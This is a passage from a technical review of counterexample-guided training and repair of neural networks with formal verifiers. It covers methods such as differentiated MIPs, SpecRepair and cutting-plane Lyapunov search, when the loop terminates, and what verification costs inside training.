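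The two gradients can differ if the worst input lies where a neuron switches. Consider a network that outputs h1 − 2·h3, with h3 = ReLU(x − t) and t = 1. Its output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls. The peak is at x = t and has height t, so lowering t by 0.1 lowers the worst output by 0.1. The gradient of a violation loss at the fixed input x = 1 can miss this effect, because neuron 3's sum is zero there and training software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. The computed gradient with respect to t is then zero. The active constraints of the MIP include x = t, so its gradient includes the effect of moving the peak.

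The gradient is well defined only if a tiny change in the weights leaves the binary variables and the active constraints unchanged. This condition fails when several solutions tie for the maximum. If neuron 2's output weight were 1, the three-neuron network would reach its maximum of 1 both at x = −1 and everywhere from x = 1 to x = 2, and each solution would give a different gradient. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) uses the same technique and notes that the gradient can still improve the network in such cases.

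### Which method is faster

Dai and colleagues compared the two methods on relatively small boxes.

| Task | Numbers describing the state | Average time, growing training sets | Average time, differentiating the MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result in 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The averages come from ten runs of each method, except on the 3D quadrotor, where there was only time for three. Two runs with growing training sets on the 2D quadrotor reached a six-hour limit and are not in the average. Counting them as six hours each would raise the average over ten runs to about 5,100 seconds. Differentiating the MIP therefore has a clear advantage on this task, at least in reliability, even though the reported averages are similar.

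On the pendulum, the growing training sets allow many gradient steps after each pair of solver calls, whereas the other method needs new solutions for every step.

Dai and colleagues suspect that the training sets fail on the larger task because the networks overfit, learning to satisfy the conditions at the stored states while large violations appear elsewhere. A grid with ten values per state variable has 100 points for the pendulum but a trillion for the 3D quadrotor, so the stored counterexamples cover far less of the space. The loss curves for the 2D quadrotor fit this explanation, since the loss fluctuated wildly from round to round with training sets but fell steadily with the differentiated MIP.

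However, they call the comparison inconclusive and report no direct test of the explanation. One test would be to add many random states to the training sets and see whether the loop then finishes. The methods in the previous section that sample around counterexamples or enumerate whole failing regions might also help, since they add more points in each round.

Wang, Andersson and Tron chose the differentiated MIP because it had done better on larger systems. They also changed the Lyapunov network so that it must increase in every direction away from the goal. This makes V positive by construction, so only the second of the two programs remains to be solved. Training took about half as long as with the original design, which they attribute to the smaller set of functions that training has to search. Their tests covered systems with two to four state variables, so they don't show whether the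 speedup extends to systems like the 3D quadrotor.

### Penalties

A simple violation loss competes with the ordinary training loss, and the ordinary loss can win. Suppose the training data for the three-neuron network contain the input x = −1 with the label 1.5, which contradicts the rule, and that training adjusts only neuron 2's output weight w. If the violation loss has weight μ, the total loss is

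(w − 1.5)² + μ·max(w − 0.8, 0).

With μ = 1, the minimum is at w = 1, where the network still exceeds the limit by 0.2. The violation disappears only when μ is at least 1.4.

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) treats retraining as a constrained optimization problem, minimizing the original loss on the original data while requiring that no known counterexample break the rule. Each counterexample starts with a penalty weight of 1, and the tool updates the weights after each round of training. The penalty is the size of the violation, so it falls to zero once the network handles that input correctly.

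SpecRepair also runs the verifier last. A general-purpose optimizer first searches for one counterexample per rule, and training removes the ones it finds. These steps repeat until the optimizer finds no more. The verifier then checks the network, and if it finds a counterexample that the optimizer missed, training resumes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that one verifier call is typically enough. In their tests on the ACAS Xu networks and two sets of image classifiers, SpecRepair repaired more networks than comparable methods, took less time and preserved accuracy.

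### Cutting away bad candidates

Each counterexample in a cutting-plane method permanently rules out part of the set of candidates, so later steps cannot undo a correction as they can in gradient descent. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutting-plane method to find a Lyapunov function for a system whose controller is a fixed ReLU network.

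The method works because the candidates are simple. With two state variables, a candidate might be V = p₁·x₁² + p₂·x₂², with p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1. The first guess is p₁ = p₂ = 0.5. Suppose the solver finds that the state (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 1.5). V then rises from 1 to 1.25, so this state is a counterexample. For V to fall there, 0.25·p₁ + 2.25·p₂ must be less than p₁ + p₂, so p₂ must be less than 0.6·p₁. This linear condition on the parameters excludes every candidate that fails at this state. The next guess comes from the centre of the remaining set, so that each new condition removes a substantial part of it.

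In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), the same group tested the method on a pendulum next to an elastic wall, controlled by a network with two layers of 20 ReLUs. The method found a quadratic Lyapunov function after 16 rounds and 13.7 seconds. With a more flexible family of functions, which also uses the system's next state, it took 11 rounds and 91 seconds and proved stability over a larger region. The solver could stop at the first clear counterexample, since any counterexample gives a valid cut.

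If the cuts leave no candidates, the method has proved that the family contains no Lyapunov function. Gradient descent can't prove this, so when it keeps failing, the engineer doesn't know whether to train longer or use a larger network. On another system with two state variables, the method ruled out one family in 1.7 seconds and another in 28, then found a Lyapunov function in a third after 73 minutes.

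This approach requires the conditions to be linear in the parameters. They can be linear in the entries of a quadratic function but not in the weights of a multilayer network, so the approach can certify an existing neural controller but can't retrain one. Under suitable assumptions, there is also a proof that the loop ends, which the next section discusses.

### Changing the weights as little as possible

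Retraining can change a network's behaviour far from the counterexample. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) use a verifier instead of gradient descent to find the smallest weight change that corrects the network's outputs on a given set of inputs.

Here the input is a constant and the changes to the weights of one layer are variables, which reverses the usual roles. The sums in that layer are then linear in the variables, and the rest of the network is an ordinary ReLU network. If the weights of two layers could change at once, the problem would contain products of variables.

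Their example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. For the input (3, 4), the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network chooses label 2, and the correct answer is label 1. With changes w₁ to w₄ to the first layer's weights, the hidden neurons compute

- ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)
- ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

and the first output is at least as high as the second exactly when the first neuron's value is at least as high as the second's. If no weight may change by more than δ, the best choice is to raise w₁ and w₃ by δ and lower w₂ and w₄ by δ. The smallest δ that works is 2/7, about 0.29, which turns both neurons off. Both outputs are then zero, so the "correction" only produces a tie. For label 1 to win outright, the first neuron has to turn on, which requires a δ above 5/7, about 0.71. As with strict inequalities in a MIP, the user should require a margin.

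The verifier checks whether a given δ is enough, and a binary search finds the smallest δ that is. To correct several inputs at once, the query must include a copy of the network for each input, which makes the query much harder to solve. A loop then verifies the modified network, adds any new counterexample to the list of inputs to correct, and repeats the search. If the loop ends, the modified network satisfies the rule with the smallest possible change to that layer.

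A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues object that these weight changes may reduce accuracy, because the query does not use the original training data, and that SMT solving limits the method to small networks. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents a successor that can change several layers.

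### Corrections that create new violations

Any method that adjusts a neural network to remove known counterexamples can make other inputs fail. Suppose the three-neuron network's output must also never be negative, and that training adjusts neuron 2's output weight and a bias added to the output. At x = −1, both have the same gradient, so each falls by 0.35. The output there drops from 1.5 to 0.8, and the right-hand range falls to at most 0.65, which removes every old violation. But the output at x = 0 is now −0.35, and every x between about −0.30 and 0.35 breaks the new lower limit.

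In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) call this the "whac-a-mole" problem and say that the method of Dai and colleagues may suffer from it. They instead propose a network that cannot break the rule. After an ordinary network proposes an output, a final layer moves it to a nearby point in the set of safe outputs. If this set has several separate pieces, a second network chooses which one to use. The final output is safe for any weights, so the network can be trained for performance.

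They tested this on a neural network controller with three hidden ReLUs that sets the acceleration of an object on a line. The network had to imitate a simple linear controller and keep the object in a safe region.

| Training | Error in imitating the target | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.000008 | no |
| Imitation, then repair | 0.8 | yes |
| ShardNet | 0.3 | yes |

Some error is unavoidable because the target controller is unsafe in places, so the fair comparison is between 0.8 and 0.3. The repair method in this test trains on computed sets of reachable states instead of individual counterexamples, so the result indicates how much error repair can add but doesn't measure the effect of counterexample-guided training. ShardNet, however, needs a description of the safe outputs for every input and solves a small optimization problem each time the network runs. Chung and Kousik have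 tried it only on systems with few variables.

Chung and Kousik's second experiment deals with false counterexamples. They trained a network much like the safety certificates of Clement and colleagues, except that it rates state-action pairs. A counterexample is a pair marked safe that leads to a state where every possible action is unsafe. An earlier method couldn't always determine whether a safe action existed, and it trained on doubtful cases as if they were real counterexamples. Chung and Kousik instead use a MIP to search for the best action before accepting a counterexample. Their certified safe set was three times as large, and training took 113 rounds instead of 444.

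Peruffo and colleagues found spurious counterexamples harmless, but theirs were within a tiny tolerance of violating the rule. Here, by contrast, each spurious counterexample trained the network to stop marking a safe combination as safe, which shrank the certified set. The evidence comes from a single simple system, but checking that counterexamples are real is easy to justify when it only requires solving a small MIP.

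### Keeping the network accurate

Ordinary training data limit the damage that corrections can do. In the example with the lower limit, a single training point at x = 0 with the label 0 would have prevented the new violation. The output at x = 0 equals the bias, so the bias would have had to stay at zero, and the correction would have changed only neuron 2's weight. The right-hand violations would then have remained for a later round.

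Wei and colleagues mix counterexamples and nearby points with the original data in proportions they can choose. They compared the resulting networks with conventionally trained ones on ordinary test data and on examples derived from the rules. In each pair below, the first number is for the conventional network and the second for the one trained with verification.

| Task | Accuracy on test data (%) | Accuracy on rule-based data (%) |
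|---|---|---|
| Predicting how long a program needs a block of memory | 86.0 / 87.6 | 23.2 / 100 |
| Estimating the number of results of a database query | 88.9 / 88.0 | 1.6 / 100 |
| Predicting delays in reading from a disk | 96.1 / 97.7 | 1.9 / 100 |
| Testing whether an item belongs to a set | 99.9 / 99.5 | 4.7 / 78.6 |

Test accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The last task has a lower score on the rule-based data because its rule allows a certain share of errors. All four networks have fewer than 15 inputs, so the counterexamples could cover the input space fairly well. The results may be worse for images.

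They also compared adding counterexamples with another common approach, which adds a penalty, computed from the verifier's bounds, to the loss. For the database index, with 145,000 keys, adding counterexamples produced a verified network in four hours, while the penalty had not produced one after 24.

Wei and colleagues run each retrained network on counterexamples from earlier rounds before they call the verifier, to catch old mistakes that return. A network that fails on any of them goes straight back to training. Combined with using several counterexamples per round and extra points around them, this check made the loop 2.8 times faster on average than a plain one. The gain varied widely. The memory task took 25 seconds instead of 175, while the database index took 47 seconds either way because its network satisfied the rules almost immediately.

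When the original training data are no longer available, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest running the original network on random inputs and using its outputs as labels. It makes sense to leave out any sample on which that network breaks the rule, since training on its label would lead the new network to make the same mistake.

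## Whether the loop ends, and whether the worst counterexample is worth finding

Counterexample-guided training stops when the verifier finds no more counterexamples, but it might never get that far. Boetius and colleagues studied when it does by treating the loop as a method for robust optimization, which means finding the best solution that satisfies a constraint for every value of some quantity. In this case, the problem is to choose the weights θ that

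minimize J(θ), subject to s(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every allowed input x,

where J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task and s is the satisfaction function. There are infinitely many inputs, so there are infinitely many constraints. The loop adds one for each counterexample the verifier finds, and training minimizes J subject to the constraints added so far.

If the loop ends, the final weights satisfy every constraint, because the verifier found no counterexample. They also minimize J among all such weights, because training minimized J under only some of the constraints, and adding the rest cannot lower the minimum. The claim about J assumes that training reaches a minimum in every round. If gradient descent stops short of one, the network still obeys the rule, but a more accurate network might obey it too.

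### Models for which the loop always ends

When the model and the satisfaction function are linear and the input set is a box, the largest violation is at a corner of the box. A box has finitely many corners (32 for five inputs), so if the loop keeps running, the verifier must eventually return the same corner twice. Training has already corrected the model at that corner, so the worst violation is zero and the loop ends. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends in this way for linear regression and similar models.

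The proof extends to a single ReLU neuron. When one input rises and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. Starting from any worst input, one can therefore move each coordinate in turn to one end of its range, reaching a corner without reducing the violation. The loop ends as long as the verifier chooses corners when several inputs tie for worst.

For linear regression, the proof also makes the loop unnecessary, because training can impose the constraints for all corners at once. Boetius and colleagues tried this on 100 small models from a database index, each with one input and therefore two corners per rule. When Gurobi solved the resulting problem directly, 72% of the models met an error limit of 100 positions, compared with 58% for SpecRepair's loop and 30% for an early version of Ouroboros, the system of Wei and colleagues. The direct method finds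 a solution whenever one exists, so the other 28% could not meet the limit.

The proof fails for networks with hidden layers, because the worst input can lie inside the box, at a point where a neuron switches on or off. In the three-neuron network, after training on x = −1 and x = 2, the worst input was x = 1. Training the hidden layer can also move these switching points. If training changes only the output weights, the switching points stay at 0 and 1. The worst input is then always −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the argument about corners applies again.

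### Two ways to run forever

The first problem is that the loop can run forever when the inputs are unbounded. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one parameter, θ, and the rule that ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) must be at least 1 for every real number x. Training minimizes ReLU(−θ), which is zero for any θ that isn't negative. If training starts at θ = 0, every x ≥ 0 breaks the rule by the same amount. If the verifier returns x = 0, training can correct it by setting θ to 1, but then every x ≥ 1 breaks the rule. The next rounds can give θ = 2, θ = 3 and so on, although the optimal solution is θ = −1.

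If x had to lie between 0 and 10, the same loop would end after at most 11 counterexamples, because each one raises θ by at least 1 and the rule holds once θ reaches 11.

The second problem can occur even with bounded inputs and a linear model, if the verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. For example, suppose the model is θ − x and its output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The smallest θ that meets this requirement is 1. Training chooses the θ closest to zero. Suppose the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Training then raises θ just enough to correct that input.

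| Round | Counterexample | θ after training | Worst remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.510 |

Every input in the second column is a genuine counterexample, but θ never passes 1/2. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would end the loop after one correction.

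A real verifier is unlikely to return such unhelpful counterexamples. If it picked them at random, θ would typically come within 0.001 of the solution after about seven rounds, but would never reach it exactly. A small safety margin in training makes the loop in this example end. SpecRepair, as Boetius and colleagues configured it, requires the satisfaction function to be at least 0.0001 at each stored counterexample. Each new counterexample must then be at least 0.0001 above the last, so there can be no more than 10,000.

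The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose training achieves a margin m at every stored counterexample, and the satisfaction function never changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs. Any new counterexample must then be more than m/L away from every earlier one, and a bounded input set has room for only finitely many such points. This holds even if the solver returns the first counterexample it finds instead of the worst. But it requires training to succeed in every round and L to stay below a fixed limit as the weights change. It also allows an enormous number of rounds, about 10^20 for five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and m = 0.0001.

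### Networks with bounded inputs

Boetius and colleagues could not settle the most important case, in which a network with hidden layers is repaired over a bounded input set using a verifier that returns the worst counterexample. The worst input can be anywhere in the set, so the argument about corners fails, but the counterexamples can't grow without bound either. The question still seems to be open. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 results for the point that repair by fine-tuning is not guaranteed to end.

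Partial answers come from research on semi-infinite programs, which are optimization problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. The standard method, the Blankenship–Falk algorithm, is the same loop, with the worst counterexample added in each round. According to a theorem in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022), if the set of candidate solutions is closed and bounded, the algorithm either stops at an optimal solution or produces a sequence whose limit points are all optimal. However, the algorithm has to find the global optimum in every round, which gradient descent on a network can't ensure. The sequence may also approach a safe network without ever reaching one. Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023) note in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite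 Programs* that the algorithm may never produce a solution that satisfies every constraint.

Some of the theory doesn't require global optima. *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (Bigi and Tomassini, 2026) combines the loop with a penalty that grows when violations persist, much as SpecRepair does. It proves that this method converges to points where no small change gives a first-order improvement, if the penalty weight stays bounded or the limit point meets a regularity condition. The proof also assumes that the constraint functions have no downward kinks like that of −ReLU(z) at zero. ReLU networks usually have such kinks, so the proof doesn't cover them.

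### The worst counterexample is not always the most useful

Turan and colleagues give an example in which the worst counterexample is a poor choice. The goal is to maximize a number w between 0 and 6, and the inputs range from 2 to 6. The constraint is roughly that no input may be smaller than w, so the answer is w = 2. Using the input 2 as the counterexample would give this answer immediately. But the violation is largest at inputs just below w, so each worst counterexample rules out only a narrow range of values. The first one lowers w from 6 to 5.81. In the tenth round w is still 4.38, and the algorithm takes 27 counterexamples to reach 2.

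One proposal is to choose the input that would change the solution most. This greatly reduced the number of rounds on standard test problems, but finding that input means solving one optimization problem inside another. For a neural network, the inner problem would be training the network.

A nearly worst counterexample can be good enough. *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (Oustry and Cerulli, 2023) studies solvers that return a violation within a fraction δ of the largest. It assumes a strongly convex objective and constraints that are linear in the parameters, which can describe a network when only its output weights are trained. Its limit on the remaining error after a given number of rounds grows by a factor of 1/(1 − δ)². Stopping the solver at 90% of the worst violation raises this limit by 23%, and stopping at half quadruples it. In the θ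 − x example, the counterexample in round 10 has only 1.3% of the worst violation, and the percentage keeps falling, so no fixed δ below 1 holds for every round.

### Methods that are certain to end

Several methods obtain a guarantee by restricting what training can change. One is the cutting-plane method of Chen and colleagues, which searches for a Lyapunov function with a few parameters. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) applies the same idea to systems whose equations are unknown. Its method ends with either a valid function or a proof that the set of valid parameters contains no ball of radius γ.

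These methods can use any counterexample, because each candidate is at the centre of the remaining parameter set, so every cut removes a substantial part of it. In the θ − x example, if θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 and training picks the midpoint, θ starts at 0.75. Every possible counterexample is above 0.75, so the next midpoint is above 1.12 and satisfies the rule. Training in the original example always made the smallest possible correction, so the failure depended on the training step as well as the verifier.

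The guaranteed maximum number of rounds is usually far higher than the number needed in practice. For three parameters scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, the formula that Hsieh and colleagues use gives about 8,800, whereas Chen and colleagues needed 16 rounds for their pendulum.

Kresse and colleagues prove that their repair method ends for controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and use one action in each. When the controller fails a safety check, the method searches for an earlier step where a different action would have avoided the failure, and changes the action only in the affected cells. The method can also end with the answer "unknown". Their controllers are circuits built from lookup tables, so the result doesn't transfer to ReLU networks with continuous weights.

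Limited precision makes the number of possible networks finite as well. Three 8-bit output weights allow about 16.8 million combinations. If training always satisfies every stored constraint, it can't return to weights the verifier has rejected, so the loop must end, though perhaps only after trying nearly every combination. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) places repair on a finite grid of weights in a different complexity class from repair with continuous weights, and warns that rounding the weights after a continuous search changes the problem. The final proof should therefore cover the rounded network.

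Another way to get a guarantee is to avoid the loop. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method that changes only the last layer of a network that certifies safety. The method solves a single linear program that imposes the certificate's conditions on a grid of states, with margins large enough to cover the states between grid points. The grid would become very large with many state variables.

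### Worst against first-found in experiments

Boetius and colleagues compared training on the first counterexample a verifier finds with training on the worst one. They used SpecRepair to train four sets of networks, and the same verifier, ERAN, to find both kinds of counterexample.

- **MNIST:** 50 repairs of a small digit classifier, each to make it robust around 25 pictures.
- **ACAS Xu:** 34 collision avoidance networks that violated the second of the ten rules.
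- **CollisionDetection:** 100 repairs of a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles collide.
- **Database index:** 50 networks with 32 hidden neurons that predict which block of a database contains a key.

The percentages in the table come from their talk. Times within 30 seconds of each other count as equal, and rows add up to less than 100% where repairs failed.

| Task | Faster with worst / first-found / equal (%) | Fewer rounds with worst / first-found / equal (%) |
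|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 86 / 8 | 56 / 20 / 24 |
| ACAS Xu | 0 / 97 / 3 | 79 / 18 / 3 |
| CollisionDetection | 9 / 10 / 74 | 56 / 28 / 9 |
| Database index | 0 / 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 / 92 |

On the two larger kinds of network, using the worst counterexamples usually saved rounds, but finding them took more time than this saved. Searching for the worst also made six of the 34 ACAS Xu repairs exceed the three-hour limit, while all 34 succeeded with first-found counterexamples. Repair took fewer rounds with first-found counterexamples in 18% of the ACAS Xu cases, which is also six networks. These are probably the same six, in which case using the worst counterexamples never took more rounds when both methods finished.

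Using the worst counterexample instead of the first one found made almost no difference to accuracy. On ACAS Xu, the median was 99.6% with both methods. On MNIST, it was 97.4% with the worst counterexamples and 97.5% with the first ones found. Some repairs failed because they ran out of time or because training couldn't remove the known counterexamples, but Boetius and colleagues saw no run with an unusually high number of rounds. Endless loops like the one in the θ − x example therefore seem rare in practice, though these tests covered only small networks and one training method.

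The results are consistent with those of Dai and colleagues, who did better on larger systems by differentiating the worst violation. Their method needs an optimal solution to compute the gradient, while SpecRepair can train on any counterexample.

### Running a gradient attack first

A falsifier can find severe counterexamples without a full search. Boetius and colleagues ran a gradient attack from ten random starting points in each round and switched to the first-found verifier once the attack found nothing more. On MNIST, the attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. Starting with the attack gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, the first-found verifier alone in 26%, and the worst-case verifier alone in none.

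On the ACAS Xu networks, the same attack generally found no counterexamples, although every network had some. SpecRepair's own optimizer found them about ten times faster than the verifier. Total time improved by a smaller factor, because the optimizer sometimes led to more rounds or made the final verifier calls slower. For the two smallest kinds of network, the verifier was fast enough that neither falsifier helped.

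Bauer-Marquart and colleagues reported that one verifier call is usually enough after such a search, but Boetius and colleagues often needed several more rounds with the verifier. Either way, a failed attack takes little time compared with a difficult verifier call, so it makes sense to try an attack first on a new kind of network and stop using it if it finds nothing.

### Several counterexamples per round

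Boetius and colleagues set every tool to return a single counterexample, so their experiments don't show whether a solution pool would help.

In theory, extra counterexamples do no harm. Each adds a constraint that the final network has to satisfy anyway, so if the loop ends, it has still solved the whole problem. The proofs for linear models and single neurons also still hold if each batch includes the worst counterexample. The direct method for linear regression is the extreme case, since it adds every corner at once and needs no further rounds. But extra counterexamples alone don't guarantee that the loop ends. In the θ − x example, the verifier could return ten inputs below 1/2 in every round, and θ would still never pass 1/2.

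Retraining on a batch of early counterexamples might save some of the rounds that worst counterexamples save, without the long search for the worst. A user could stop the solver after, say, five counterexamples, or once the largest violation found is within 50% of the solver's bound on the largest possible one. Boetius and colleagues leave verifiers between the two extremes, stopping at the first counterexample and finding the worst, to future work.

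The main risk of a larger batch of counterexamples is that training has to satisfy more constraints at once. In a few of the CollisionDetection and database repairs, SpecRepair could remove the counterexamples found by one search tool but not those found by another. A larger batch could make such failures more common, especially while the network still breaks the rule in many places.

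## What verification costs inside a training loop

Counterexample-guided training calls the verifier in every round, so it is practical only for networks that the verifier can check many times. How long each call takes depends mostly on how many cases the solver has to examine.

### The worst case

Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one may take a long search. In their work on Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Thousands of other problems, many from logic and scheduling, are also NP-complete, and each can be translated into any other. A method that solved every case of one problem quickly would therefore solve them all quickly, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

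A small logical formula shows how the translation works. To find out whether "(p or q) and (not p or not r)" can be true, let p, q and r be network inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for "true". The network adds up these terms:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), which reaches its maximum of 1 when p + q is at least 1
- 1 − ReLU(p + r − 1), which reaches its maximum of 1 when p + r is at most 1
- ReLU(2v − 1) − v for each input v, which is zero at v = 0 and v = 1 and negative in between

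The output reaches 2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and both halves of the formula are true, as with p = 1, q = 0 and r = 0. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the rule "the output stays below 2" has a counterexample. Longer formulas need only a few more ReLUs per variable and clause, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve all such formulas quickly.

In the worst case for branch and bound, no bound is tight enough to rule out a case until every undecided neuron has a fixed state. Each split doubles the number of cases, so n undecided neurons produce 2^n cases. At one millisecond per case, 30 undecided neurons would take 12 days and 40 would take 35 years.

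### Why most searches are shorter

Most searches end long before that, because the bounds usually settle a case after a few splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four ReLUs and therefore 16 possible combinations of states. The verifier proves the rule with four splits, which leave only five cases. It computes nine bounds, one for the original problem and eight for the subproblems.

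The difference is much larger on real networks. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tested image classifiers with 512 to 6,756 neurons on input sets chosen to require a search. Most of the search trees still had only 100 to 500 nodes.

The next search may not be short. In the Reluplex tests, a larger input set raised the proof time for one network from seconds to hours.

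### A time budget for the loop

The total time includes training, finding counterexamples and the final proof. Suppose each training run takes 60 seconds, finding a counterexample takes 20 seconds and the final proof 30 minutes. If the verifier finds 19 counterexamples before the network passes, the loop needs 20 training runs. The table shows how some changes would affect the total.

| Change | Training (s) | Finding counterexamples (s) | Final proof (s) | Total (min) |
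|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 380 | 1,800 | 56 |
| A falsifier finds each counterexample in 1 s | 1,200 | 19 | 1,800 | 50 |
| Several counterexamples per call cut the failed checks to 9 | 600 | 180 | 1,800 | 43 |
| The final proof takes half as long | 1,200 | 380 | 900 | 41 |
| The solver finds the worst counterexample, in 600 s, and 11 checks fail | 720 | 6,600 | 1,800 | 152 |

With these invented numbers, making the falsifier 20 times faster saves only six minutes, which is why it helps to measure all three parts before choosing what to speed up.

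When a network must obey several rules, the order of the checks can matter more than the speed of the solver. Suppose the network already satisfies four other rules, each of which takes 30 minutes to prove. Proving all four again in each of the 20 rounds would add 40 hours. Waiting to prove them until the broken rule holds would add two hours, provided that retraining hasn't broken any of them.

The share of time spent on solving differs greatly between real networks. In Zavatteri and colleagues' household robot experiments, solving took a tiny share of the total time for one network but more than two minutes per round for another that was only slightly larger.

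### What retraining invalidates

The 40 hours of repeated proofs are necessary because a proof depends on the weights, which retraining changes. Bounds computed for the old weights can make the solver "prove" a false rule. Suppose retraining changes the third sum in the three-neuron network from x − 1 to 1.2x − 1. Its range was −2 to 1 and is now −2.2 to 1.4. If the user keeps the old bounds, the big-M constraints force the sum to stay between −2 and 1, which excludes every x below −0.83 or above 1.67. The solver would report a highest output of 1.25, although the network still outputs 1.5 at x = −1.

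Changing the weights also invalidates cuts and conflict clauses, but anything that depends only on layers before the first one that training changed stays valid. If training adjusts only the output weights, every hidden neuron keeps its bounds, and the solver can reuse even exact bounds, which take a lot of computation, in each round.

### How large the networks have been

Studies that put an exact solver in the training loop have mostly used networks with no more than a few hundred hidden neurons.

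| Study | Verifier | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella | solver with a coarser copy of the network | 3 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2D drone | mixed-integer solver | 10 in the controller, 24 in the Lyapunov network |
| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis | mixed-integer solver | 60 |
| Zavatteri and colleagues | Gurobi | up to 100 |
| Clement and colleagues, pendulum | mixed-integer solver or α,β-CROWN | up to 128 |
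| Abate and colleagues | Z3 | up to 200, not ReLUs |
| Boetius and colleagues, ACAS Xu | ERAN | 300 |

Tjeng and colleagues could verify a far larger image classifier because few neurons can switch on or off when a picture changes only slightly. A controller has to be verified over a whole operating region, where far more neurons can switch. The program may also contain several networks at once. Checking that a Lyapunov function decreases, for example, requires the controller, the model of the robot and two copies of the Lyapunov network, one for the current state and one for the next.

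### Verifiers on graphics processors

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes a linear bound on the output instead of solving a linear program for each case. A linear function over a box is always largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. In the three-neuron example, the bound y ≤ 5/3 + x/6 is highest at x = 2 because the coefficient of x is positive. Running the network at x = 2 gives y = 1, which breaks the rule y ≤ 0.8.

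These calculations suit a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many similar operations at once. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously. They say SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because these methods make limited use of such hardware.

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) explain that linear programming solvers typically run on the CPU and would slow down a GPU that handles thousands of subproblems. If the corner point turns out to be a spurious counterexample, they also use it to choose which neuron to split next. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on the output, and one's sum ranges from −2 to 18 while the other's ranges from −4 to 4. If their sums at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0,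 the relaxation overstates the first neuron's output by 1 and the second's by 2. The method splits the second neuron to remove the larger error, whereas a simple rule would split the first because its range is wider. On image classifiers, this method produced smaller search trees and shorter verification times than established splitting rules.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compares eight verifiers, without tuning their settings, on 79 networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the table shows how many of 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks six of the tools answered. The questions allowed changes of up to 0.012 per pixel, and the time limit was one hour per question.

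| Verifier | Hardware | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | one CPU core | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | one CPU core | 871 | 915 |
| VeriNet | one CPU core | 1,799 | 841 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |

The GPU tools solved more queries overall, but the comparison is uneven because they had a whole graphics card while the CPU tools had a single core. König chose the tools partly from the top ranks of the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so newer ones are missing. None of the six simply passes the problem to Gurobi. Zhang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a cloud machine with 60 virtual CPUs and mention no GPU. For 12 of their 15 networks, its average speed was within 10% of that of ordinary branch and bound, so much of its advantage probably depends on having a GPU.

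No verifier was best at everything. When König gave Neurify and VeriNet half an hour each on the photographs, together they solved 963 verification problems, more than either solved alone in an hour. Someone building a training loop could therefore try two or three verifiers in the first few rounds and keep the fastest.

### Stopping at a large enough violation

Any counterexample can serve as a training point, so the solver can stop when it finds one whose violation exceeds a chosen threshold. Gurobi's BestObjStop setting does this. In the three-neuron network, a threshold of 0.15 would stop the search at the first relaxation, which leads to x = 1 and a violation of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the solver would continue to x = −1.

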